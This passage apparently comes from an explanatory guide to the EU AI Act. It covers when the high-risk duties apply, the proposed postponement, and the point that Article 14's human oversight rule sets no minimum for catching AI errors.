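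The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 for systems in listed areas such as credit scoring and justice, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Developers should check the current dates in the Act's consolidated text.

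Article 14 does not set a minimum for how many of the AI's errors people must catch. A provider could warn its users about automation bias, show them explanations and give them an override button, and the users might still follow wrong advice as often as the clinicians in the 2023 trial did. Measuring error recovery with the intended users would give much better evidence that the oversight works.
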